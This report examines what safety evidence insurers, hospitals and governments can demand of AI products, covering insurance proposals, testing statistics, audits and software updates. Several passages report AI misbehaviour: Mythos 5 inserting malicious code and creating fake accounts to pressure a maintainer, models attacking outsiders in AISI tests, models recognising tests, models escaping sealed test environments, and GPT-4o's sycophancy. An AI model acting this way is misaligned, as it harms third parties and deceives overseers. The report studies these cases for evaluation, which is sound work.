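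Insurers overlooked the risk of terrorism and covered it for free until the attacks of September 11, 2001. After $32.5 billion in insured losses, they excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Major construction projects stalled because banks often would not lend without terrorism insurance, and the government had to step in. The insurers' refusal put great pressure on building owners, but an owner could not have obtained cover by proving that a building was safe.

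### Trout's proposals for compulsory cover

In the 2024 paper on catastrophic losses, Trout proposes to treat developers of the most advanced models much as American law treats nuclear operators. For a defined class of AI catastrophes, the developer alone would be liable up to a fixed limit, even if it had been careful. It would also have to carry insurance. Trout suggests that setting the limit far above $200 billion would not make developers any more careful.

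The 2025 article adds that a few leading developers would each need at least about $2 billion of cover, and that the policy could not exclude risks such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent, because it would not be independent enough to restrain them.

Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of such cover might cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit per year, and Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they did not, the government could force insurers to create a joint pool.

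Trout expects much less from a law requiring many developers and deployers to carry smaller policies of around $100 million. Insurers would compete for business, wait to learn about the risk from claims, and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The largest firms would insure themselves through their own captive insurers. Of Trout's options, this law is the closest to a rule requiring insurers of hospitals or banks to demand safety evidence, so even a leading advocate of insurance doubts that such a rule would do much.

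Trout proposes a compulsory government scheme for disasters that private insurance cannot cover. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk, and the money would help fund safety research. Under the nuclear scheme, the fee depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not lower it by running the plant more safely.

Experts, including the developers, would regularly be surveyed about the risks. They would also predict each other's answers, and the survey would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than predicted. Under certain assumptions, this rewards honest answers. Developers would still have a reason to understate the risks, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. But honest experts can all be wrong, and their errors would be hard to detect because there are no past AI catastrophes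 to learn from.

Several other objections apply to some or all of these plans:

- Liability without fault could be expensive. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that it would often duplicate health insurance and other cover that victims already have, and that buyers would pay for the duplication through higher prices.
- Insurers may overlook a new kind of disaster entirely, as they did with the scale of the 2001 attacks and with long pandemic lockdowns. Trout acknowledges this but doubts that governments would do better.
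- A badly designed government guarantee could subsidise risky behaviour, and a costly insurance requirement could protect large developers from smaller competitors.
- Private oversight could leave the government with less expertise of its own.

Trout now works for the AI insurance seller AIUC but says the company did not fund the research. The proposals would also help insurers' customers by capping what they could owe.

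### What would give an insurer's refusal force?

A legal duty to insure would make the biggest difference. A deployer required to carry AI cover would have to satisfy an insurer or stop operating, however few assets it had. Contracts can have a similar effect. According to Trout, developers can hardly sell to large companies without general liability and cyber policies. But those customers would need to check that the policies cover AI, because a developer could have a valid certificate for a policy that excludes AI.

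A duty to insure can also weaken the insurer's power to refuse. If no insurer will offer the required cover, the government must either let the activity stop or arrange for someone to insure it. Trout's joint pool would provide cover that the market would not, and antitrust law would prevent a mutual from arbitrarily excluding a developer. Such insurers could still charge developers more if their safety evidence was poor, or make certain tests a condition of cover, but they would be under pressure to insure every developer on some terms.

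The law would also have to make someone clearly liable for the harm. In the 1910s, American laws made employers responsible for injuries at work, which gave their insurers a reason to send inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Without that liability, insurers would have had much less reason to inspect. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery accounts for part of the drop.

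Insurers would also need a common minimum standard to stop deployers from shopping around for the most lenient insurer. Competition law limits what rival insurers can agree among themselves, so Trout and colleagues want industry bodies, regulators and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) to lead the work on shared standards.

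## What evidence could an insurer or a deployer ask for?

A minimum standard for AI products would have to specify what evidence counts, as the five Blue Cross criteria do for medical treatments. Developers and outside testers already produce safety evidence such as benchmark scores, tests on the intended task, trials with users, adversarial tests, audits and incident records. Each of these can be useful but can also make a product look safer than it is.

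### Tests and trials

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Every product is tested on the same set, so a buyer can compare rivals cheaply. The scores will be too high if the questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Benchmark tasks are also like exam questions, which may be quite different from the buyer's own work.

A deployer can get more relevant evidence by running the product on its own past cases, as the University of Michigan did with Epic's sepsis model. But past cases can't show how staff will respond to the output. For example, nurses who receive too many false alerts may start to ignore the correct ones.

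A trial with users can show whether a model helps them. In a randomised study released in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to three language models, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may help users more, but a benchmark score would not show whether they do.

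Trials with users are slow and test only one version of a product. They are also too small to detect rare harms.

In adversarial testing, testers try to make the product fail, for example by hiding instructions in a document that an AI agent will read (prompt injection). A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if every attack fails, the test shows only that these testers did not find one in the time they had. High scores can also be misleading, because an attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in 10,000 works and a program makes 50,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%.

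### Audits and incident records

An auditor can examine material that outside testers cannot, such as source code, internal test results and records of who approved a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and public products. When a developer gives an assessor private access, the developer can strongly influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessor publishes. A favourable report may therefore leave out the most worrying part of the business.

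Incident records come from real use, but a single entry can be hard to interpret. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity test on the model at the time. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, lists software developers and GitHub users among those allegedly harmed, but AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

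Incident counts are also hard to turn into failure rates because developers rarely publish how often their products are used. Trout and colleagues try to get around this by comparing an index of incidents with an index of usage, but acknowledge biases in both.

Even a developer with full access to its own records has to search hard for incidents. Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off. To look for others, the company had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. Claude found the same four and no others as serious. A hospital or an insurer could not run that search, so it would have to trust both Anthropic and the Anthropic model that reviewed the transcripts.

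### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a product fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester sees none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 becomes about 4.7 if the tester sees one failure and about 6.3 if the tester sees two.

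| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A small sample with no errors is therefore weak evidence that a product's error rate is low. The autism app Canvas Dx was right in all 42 of its definite results in primary care, but its true error rate could still be about 7%.

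A limit of 1 in 10,000 is not very demanding for a popular product, since a chatbot that holds a million conversations a year could meet it and still fail about 100 times. But if a clinician needs five minutes to check each answer, 30,000 trials take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Software can grade the answers faster, but it will miss some failures. If it catches only half of them, the tester needs 60,000 clean trials.

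Medicines rarely meet this standard before approval either. Trials with 3,000 patients in total can rule out only harms that affect more than about 1 in 1,000 patients, and regulators rely on reports from later use to find rarer ones. A buyer that demanded 30,000 tests of an AI product without a failure would be asking for more evidence than most drug makers provide, though automated software tests cost much less than trials on patients.

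The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and AI tests often are not. A tester may write 300 questions and produce 100 variations of each. If a model handles one variation correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too, so the extra trials add less information than their number suggests. A standard correction is:

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of variations per question and r is the correlation between their results. With 30,000 trials, 100 variations per question and a modest correlation of 0.1, the effective number of trials is about 2,750. Even if none of the trials failed, the results would rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 900.

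The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose the test questions represent 99% of what users ask, and the product never fails on those. If it fails 5% of the time on the remaining 1%, perhaps because those users write in another language or describe an unusual illness, its overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000. More trials on the familiar questions would never reveal these failures. Users also change their behaviour once they have a product, and attackers look for the cases that testers missed.

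Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test scores when setting prices, as a partial substitute for claims history. That could work for frequent, cheap mistakes, such as a shop's chatbot quoting the wrong refund policy, because a few thousand trials can measure how often they happen. It would work much less well for rare disasters, which may account for most of an insurer's potential losses.

### Models that recognise a test

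A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. AISI encountered this problem while investigating the July incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's tests of eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each model received a target it was allowed to attack and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded whether it tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders unconnected to the challenge. They also read the models' reasoning to see why any of them held back.

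| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
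| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. A buyer who saw only the percentages would miss this and rate GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 as equally safe.

The newer Anthropic models had much better results than Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models' behaviour had improved or they had just become better at detecting tests. The possibility of being in a behavioural test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in the newer models' runs.

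Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it might have been more careful if it had believed its targets were real. The attacks still broke its instructions, and the researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

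The problem has appeared in more than one experiment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The share was highest in the scenarios that mattered most, such as those where the model could resist being shut down.

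More realistic tests may help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. The result dates from April, and later models may be better at detecting simulations. A model's ability to recognize a test matters less for narrow products, because software that scores X-rays does not reason about why it has received an image.

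Watching how a model behaves gives better evidence than a questionnaire about its values or how it would act. In another experiment, AISI's researchers added more and more evidence to Mythos 5's notes that its target was a real, uninvolved person. When they asked the model directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its task. When they let it keep working, it attacked just as often as before. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

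All these tests ran with the models' cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so they measure what the models tend to do, not how often the products on sale would cause harm. An insurer would need evidence about the products with their safeguards on.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that the insurance seller AIUC launched in 2025. According to the security specialist Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 requirements in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Audits are annual, with quarterly tests in between.

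The assessment covers both the agent's behavior and the company's paperwork. Sensiba, an auditor accredited by AIUC, states that an auditor must review the product's code, settings and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified. BSI, the British standards body, audits the seller's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. According to ElevenLabs, a certified voice-software company, the safety requirements include a written list of risks, testing before release, controls against harmful outputs and a way to pass risky outputs to a human.

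The seller has much control over the assessment. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which of its products to certify, with which tools and data. The seller also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

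A larger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. That is a real incentive, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself rather than passes to other insurers.

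The arrangement has some advantages. Rune Kvist of AIUC told Fortune (2025) that a company whose agent passes the audit could get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags. Insurers also funded Underwriters Laboratories when it began. But most of the Blue Cross technology center's advisory panel were medical experts with no ties to a payer. AIUC-1 would similarly be more credible if a body that sold no insurance accredited its auditors. AIUC does have outside advisers, and Schellman, its first accredited auditor, says that a group of more than 60 corporate security leaders developed the standard.

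Medical assessors would ask whether AIUC-1 measures outcomes or only procedures. It comes closer to measuring outcomes than ISO 42001, an international standard that certifies how a company manages AI in general. But resistance to adversarial prompts is still a stand-in for outcomes, like the tumour shrinkage that persuaded some judges in the transplant cases. Certification would be much stronger evidence if certified agents caused fewer losses than similar uncertified ones. AIUC could help establish whether they do by publishing its claims data once it has enough claims.

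### Assurance levels for audits

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. The auditors would examine a company's models, computer security and decision-making, including how it uses AI internally. They would look for deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels:

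- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses a particular system. The paper recommends this level for advanced AI in general.
- Level 2 gives the auditor more private information and a wider view of the company's risks. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 would require less and less trust in the company. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to affect the conclusions. Neither level is technically or organisationally possible yet.

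The levels rate the audit, not the product. A level 4 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company was careless, so an insurer that asked only for the level would not learn whether the product was safe. It would need to read the findings promptly, because Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

These audits would also give deployers only part of the evidence they need. A hospital wants to know how often a particular chatbot gives its patients dangerous advice, and a developer's audit could show that the underlying model's safeguards work without measuring how often this happens. The audit would be more useful for assessing the shared failures that worry insurers most, since many products depend on the same few models.

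The paper has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Two work for AIUC, and several others belong to organisations that evaluate AI and would gain work if audits became normal. The paper does address the main conflict of interest. It proposes an official body to oversee auditors, rules to stop companies seeking out lenient ones, and research into ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the company under audit.

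*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) argues that ISO certification shows whether a company followed the right procedures, but not whether a particular system should run in a particular hospital. It proposes deciding whether to allow each use of an AI system by scoring it on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on outsiders, human control and the quality of its records. A system that fell short on any one score would fail, just as a treatment fails if it misses any one of the Blue Cross criteria.

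This proposal is the closest to a medical coverage decision, but Saparning offers no data showing that the scores would predict harm. The paper also defines a higher risk score as more expected harm, yet its formula approves a system only if the score is above a threshold. Presumably a higher score is meant to indicate less expected harm.

### Hospitals that refuse products

Some health systems do turn AI products down. *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), an article from the American Hospital Association, reports that the 150-hospital system CommonSpirit Health dropped an AI scribe, which drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The seller could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data when they were renegotiating the contract. The 25-member committee that made the decision has also rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. The article does not give the reasons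 for those rejections, so some may have had nothing to do with safety.

Other hospitals have become more demanding. Parkview Health in Indiana requires several rounds of validation for tools that influence diagnosis or treatment, and a lighter review for tools such as scheduling assistants (Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*). Boston Children's Hospital now compares competing products before it signs a large contract. Its innovation chief admits that it bought some earlier products too hastily (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?*). Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25* quotes an executive whose one-hospital system ended AI pilots that had not been proven in real clinical work, or that Epic was likely to duplicate. The second reason is about cost and convenience, and would apply even to a perfectly safe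 product.

It is hard to say how common such checks are. In a survey described in Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, 23 of 25 health system executives (92%) reported that their systems evaluated outside AI tools before using them, with methods ranging from formal test cases to limited pilots. In Nong and colleagues' much larger national survey, only 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy locally. The surveys asked different questions, and an executive could honestly count a short pilot as an evaluation.

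*Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025), from the Association of Health Care Journalists, reports that Nong and colleagues found local testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models. Nong's team suggested that other hospitals might skip testing because of the cost, a lack of technical staff or a belief that nobody requires it. A small rural hospital can't easily run 30,000 trials or refuse a model that comes with its health record software.

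Shared assessments would help such hospitals more than another instruction to test. For now, they have shared documents such as the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), which contains about 15 pages of questions for sellers, sample contract terms and an appendix on checking quality. Each hospital still has to judge the sellers' answers itself.

### Governments and large companies

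In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply and had to stop any high-impact use that didn't meet the requirements. An agency that cannot see a product's code or data must test it another way, such as by sending it questions and checking the answers.

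These rules come close to the proposal for AI deployers, because they make a very large buyer responsible for obtaining evidence and require it to stop if it has none. But they set no maximum failure rate, so each agency decides how many errors are too many. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the requirements. Brundage and colleagues would go further by making developer audits part of government purchasing and requiring the leading AI companies to have insurance that explicitly covers AI.

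The House of Representatives, which those rules do not cover, barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024 because it might leak House data to unapproved cloud services. In September 2025, House leaders announced that staff would get a version with stronger data protections.

In England, the NHS asks sellers of health software for a clinical safety case, a document that describes how the product could harm patients and what the maker has done about it. The hospital or clinic must then assess the risks of using the product in its own setting. NHS England applied these requirements to AI scribes in its April 2025 guidance. Two months later, it warned NHS organisations that non-compliant products were already in wide use. A safety case consists largely of reasoning about hazards and can be complete without a measured rate of harm.

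Large companies have refused AI products too, mostly over confidentiality. In 2023, Samsung banned staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools after an engineer uploaded sensitive code. About 60% of business leaders in a survey cited by Trout and colleagues said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. This puts some pressure on developers, but they don't learn from it what evidence would persuade buyers.

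Where the reason is known, buyers most often refused because of what might happen to their data. None cited a measured rate of harm to patients or customers. That may be because privacy law and security contracts give buyers definite requirements to enforce, whereas few buyers have decided what failure rate they would accept. Companies may also keep quiet about products they reject for poor test results, so public cases probably understate how often they reject products for that reason.

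### The audits that six companies agreed to

In early December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors, form internal safety teams and announce timetables for technical controls by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

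The commitments are voluntary, and they apply to developers, not to the hospitals and banks that buy their products. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That aim fits the AISI incident well, but it has little to do with whether a chatbot gives a patient bad advice.

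Developers can also withdraw from voluntary testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September without first submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI included the model in its later investigation, but by then customers could already use it. Deployers and insurers could make such testing harder to skip by refusing to use or cover new models until they had seen the results. They could do the same with the new audits if the six companies let them read the findings.

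## What happens to the evidence when the product is updated?

Even if deployers could read every audit, the findings would apply to a version that the developer may soon replace. A developer can change almost everything about an AI product and keep its name. Drugs seldom have this problem. A tablet sold today contains the same molecule as the tablets in the original trial, so a payer can still rely on a trial from the 1990s. Doses and patients may change, but a manufacturer that altered the molecule would have a new drug and would need to test it.

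### What can change, and who changes it

A deployer controls only some of the parts that determine how an AI product behaves:

| Part | Who usually changes it | Does the deployer find out? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer | Usually if the model gets a new name, but not always if the name stays the same |
| Instructions the product receives before each task | The seller, and sometimes the deployer | Only about its own changes, in many cases |
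| Tools and data the product can use | The seller, the deployer or an outside supplier | Often not, if an outside supplier makes the change |
| Safeguards, such as filters | The developer or seller | Seldom in detail, because details could help attackers |
| Connected equipment | The deployer or the equipment maker | Yes, but it may not realise that the change affects the AI |

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) discusses how the maker of ContaCT, the stroke software that Medicare agreed to pay extra for, could improve it by training it on more scans or letting it use patients' health records as well. Adding health records would need special care, because the information in them, and which parts of it are missing, can vary over time.

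Some developers let business customers stay on a specific version of a model, but only until the developer retires it. If an update introduces a fault, customers who use the latest version all receive it at about the same time, which adds to the risk of shared failures that insurers fear.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

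OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The company had tested the update in four ways before releasing it:

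- Its standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).
- Its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy.

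OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on flattery because people may prefer an answer that agrees with them. A deployer that had asked for the test scores would have received good ones, but would have missed the most useful warning, which was an opinion and not part of any score.

Deployers also had little notice. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and its release notes contained too little about what had changed. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year. OpenAI has since concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations, and block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when other results look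 good.

### When a mammography machine gets new software

An AI product's results can also change when nobody has updated the AI. Researchers in Aberdeen found this when they tested Mia, which looks for breast cancer, on stored mammograms from 55,916 routine screening visits in north-east Scotland between 2016 and 2019. Mia gives each set of images a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score reaches a threshold.

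At the maker's standard threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled. Mia's maker had trained and tested it on images from several brands of machine, but nobody had evaluated it on the model used in Aberdeen.

The maker then set a higher threshold using local data, which exposed a second problem. Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, on different dates, and each jump coincided with an upgrade to that machine's own software. In a typical month, Mia would have recalled 8% to 13% of women before the upgrades and 24% to 39% afterwards. The first human reader's recall rate hardly changed.

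The upgrades are a convincing explanation because the machines received them at different times, while a change in the women being screened would probably have affected all the machines together. Using separate thresholds for the old and new machine software lowered Mia's overall recall rate to 13.0%, and Mia still flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found. The researchers used old images, so no woman was recalled because of Mia, but a hospital that had relied on it would have had about three times as many recalls.

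In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) describe such a change in the images as hardly visible to the human eye. They collected settings from 498 mammography machines in the UK and found between two and seven software versions in use for each of the seven machine models. Some clinics also had their own image settings. A test at one hospital may therefore be a poor guide to how the same version of an AI product will perform at another.

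Google had a similar problem when it tested its mammography AI in the NHS. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the product did well on 115,973 stored mammograms from five screening services. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. Data from the new cases differed enough from the stored data that the product needed a new threshold.

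A new threshold can fix the problem, but Mia's maker needed images and results from more than 16,000 screening visits to choose one, and many clinics could not easily supply that much data. A clinic would also have to notice the problem first, and its staff might not think to check the AI after a routine upgrade to an X-ray machine.

### The Swedish trial and the version on sale

The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening is among the best evidence for any medical AI product. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its full results. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with an AI product called Transpara. Transpara helped determine whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and marked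 suspicious areas for them.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, cancers that appear between screening visits after a mammogram that seemed clear. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and they could. Screening with AI also found more of the cancers (80.5%, compared with 73.8% without it) and did not raise more false alarms.

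By the time these results came out, the maker, ScreenPoint Medical, already had a newer version on the market:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The trial begins, using version 1.7.0 |
| December 2022 | The last women join |
| November 2024 | The FDA clears version 2.1.0 |
| December 2024 | Two years have passed since the last women joined |
| January 2026 | *The Lancet* publishes the full results |

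The researchers could hardly have avoided this. An interval cancer can take up to two years to appear, so even if they had analysed the data immediately, the new version would have reached the American market before they had results. Applied Radiology's *Transpara Nets New FDA Clearance for Breast AI* (2024) reports that version 2.1 was also approved for sale in Europe by early December 2024.

ScreenPoint Medical's announcement of the results, *MASAI RCT* (2026), credits the company's product by brand name with contributing to a 12% reduction in interval cancers, though that reduction could be due to chance. A hospital reading the announcement could easily assume that the trial had tested the version it was about to buy.

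Some customers did have software close to the version in the trial. German clinics used version 1.7.3 in 2023 and 2024. The maker says it has the same algorithm as 1.7.0, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If so, the trial's results should apply to 1.7.3. A hospital with access to both versions could check by running a few thousand stored images through each and comparing the scores. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that an American hospital group adopted version 1.7.4-A in March 2024. The group apparently still used it after the FDA cleared 2.1.0. Hospitals that update late may therefore have better evidence for their product than those that buy the newest one.

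The FDA (2024) cleared version 2.1.0 after ScreenPoint tested it on 10,207 stored examinations, 1,350 of them from women with cancer. At a setting that correctly identified 97% of the women without cancer, it found 80.8% of the cancers on standard mammograms. ScreenPoint concluded that it was more accurate than version 1.7.2. The new version can also compare a woman's images with her earlier ones. But no radiologists took part in these tests, so they cannot show whether women screened with the new version have fewer interval cancers.

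Researchers in Norway made a more direct comparison in January 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes how they ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 examinations from 2009 to 2018:

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening that received the top risk score | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers that received the top risk score | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |

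The new version was better at flagging cancers that the radiologists had found without it, but no better at flagging those they had missed. The missed cancers matter more for the Swedish trial's main outcome.

The nearly equal totals also hide changes for individual women. According to AuntMinnieEurope, 33% of the interval cancers kept a high score with both versions, which would be 66 of the 200. If so, about 24 lost the top score with the update and about 23 gained it. The researchers concluded that "the net benefit of using AI in clinical practice remains unknown". Nobody has shown that version 2.1 does about as well as the version in the trial, though a hospital could reasonably expect it to.

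Even a version number may not identify a product exactly. In August 2026 the FDA cleared a further submission for Transpara under the same version number, 2.1.0, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database. It was a "special" submission, which makers use for changes to their own devices.

### How many cases does a comparison need?

A deployer does not need to repeat the Swedish trial after every update. It could instead run a narrower test, called a non-inferiority test, to check whether the new version makes clearly more errors than the old one. The deployer first chooses the largest increase in errors it would tolerate, called the margin, and accepts the new version only if the results rule out an increase that large.

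Suppose the old version makes errors in 2% of cases and the deployer would tolerate an increase of up to 1 percentage point. It wants no more than a 2.5% chance of accepting a version that is a full point worse (a one-sided 2.5% test). It also wants a 90% chance of accepting a version that is exactly as good as the old one (90% power). If it tests each version on separate cases, it needs approximately:

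cases per version = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the error rate (0.02) and d is the margin (0.01). The values 1.96 and 1.28 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 2.5% and 90% targets. The formula gives about 4,100 cases per version, or 8,200 for each comparison. If the product changes every month, the deployer needs about 99,000 cases a year. At five minutes per case, checking the answers would take more than 8,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for about four people.

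As with the rule of three, the numbers rise quickly for rarer errors and tighter limits:

| Error rate | Margin | Cases per version | Cases per year with monthly updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 point | 4,100 | 99,000 |
| 2% | 0.5 points | 16,500 | 395,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 84,000 | 2 million |

Software allows a cheaper method that drug trials usually can't use. A tester can give both versions the same cases, as the Norwegian researchers did, and look only at those where one version is right and the other wrong. The formula becomes:

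cases = (1.96 + 1.28)² × q ÷ d²

Here q is the share of cases on which exactly one version makes an error. If the versions are similar and q is 1%, the deployer needs only about 1,050 cases per update, or 12,600 a year with monthly updates. Running both versions on the same cases works well for X-rays, but less well for conversations, because a user's next message depends on the product's last answer. The deployer could save more by reusing the same 1,050 cases every month, but the developer might, deliberately or not, tune the product to pass that test.

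Frequent testing also leads to more mistakes. The deployer would wrongly reject one in ten updates that were exactly as good as the old version, so the chance of accepting all 12 such updates in a year would be 28%. If every update were a full point worse than the version before it, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one passed.

### How small losses add up

A test that tolerates a small loss can also let many small losses accumulate. Suppose each monthly update has an error rate 0.2 percentage points higher than the version it would replace. With 4,100 cases per version, the first such update has about a 70% chance of passing. That chance falls to a little over half as errors become more common, because the results become noisier. In a typical year, about seven of the 12 updates would pass, and the error rate would rise from 2% to about 3.4%. The total increase would exceed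 the margin, although each update's increase was well below it.

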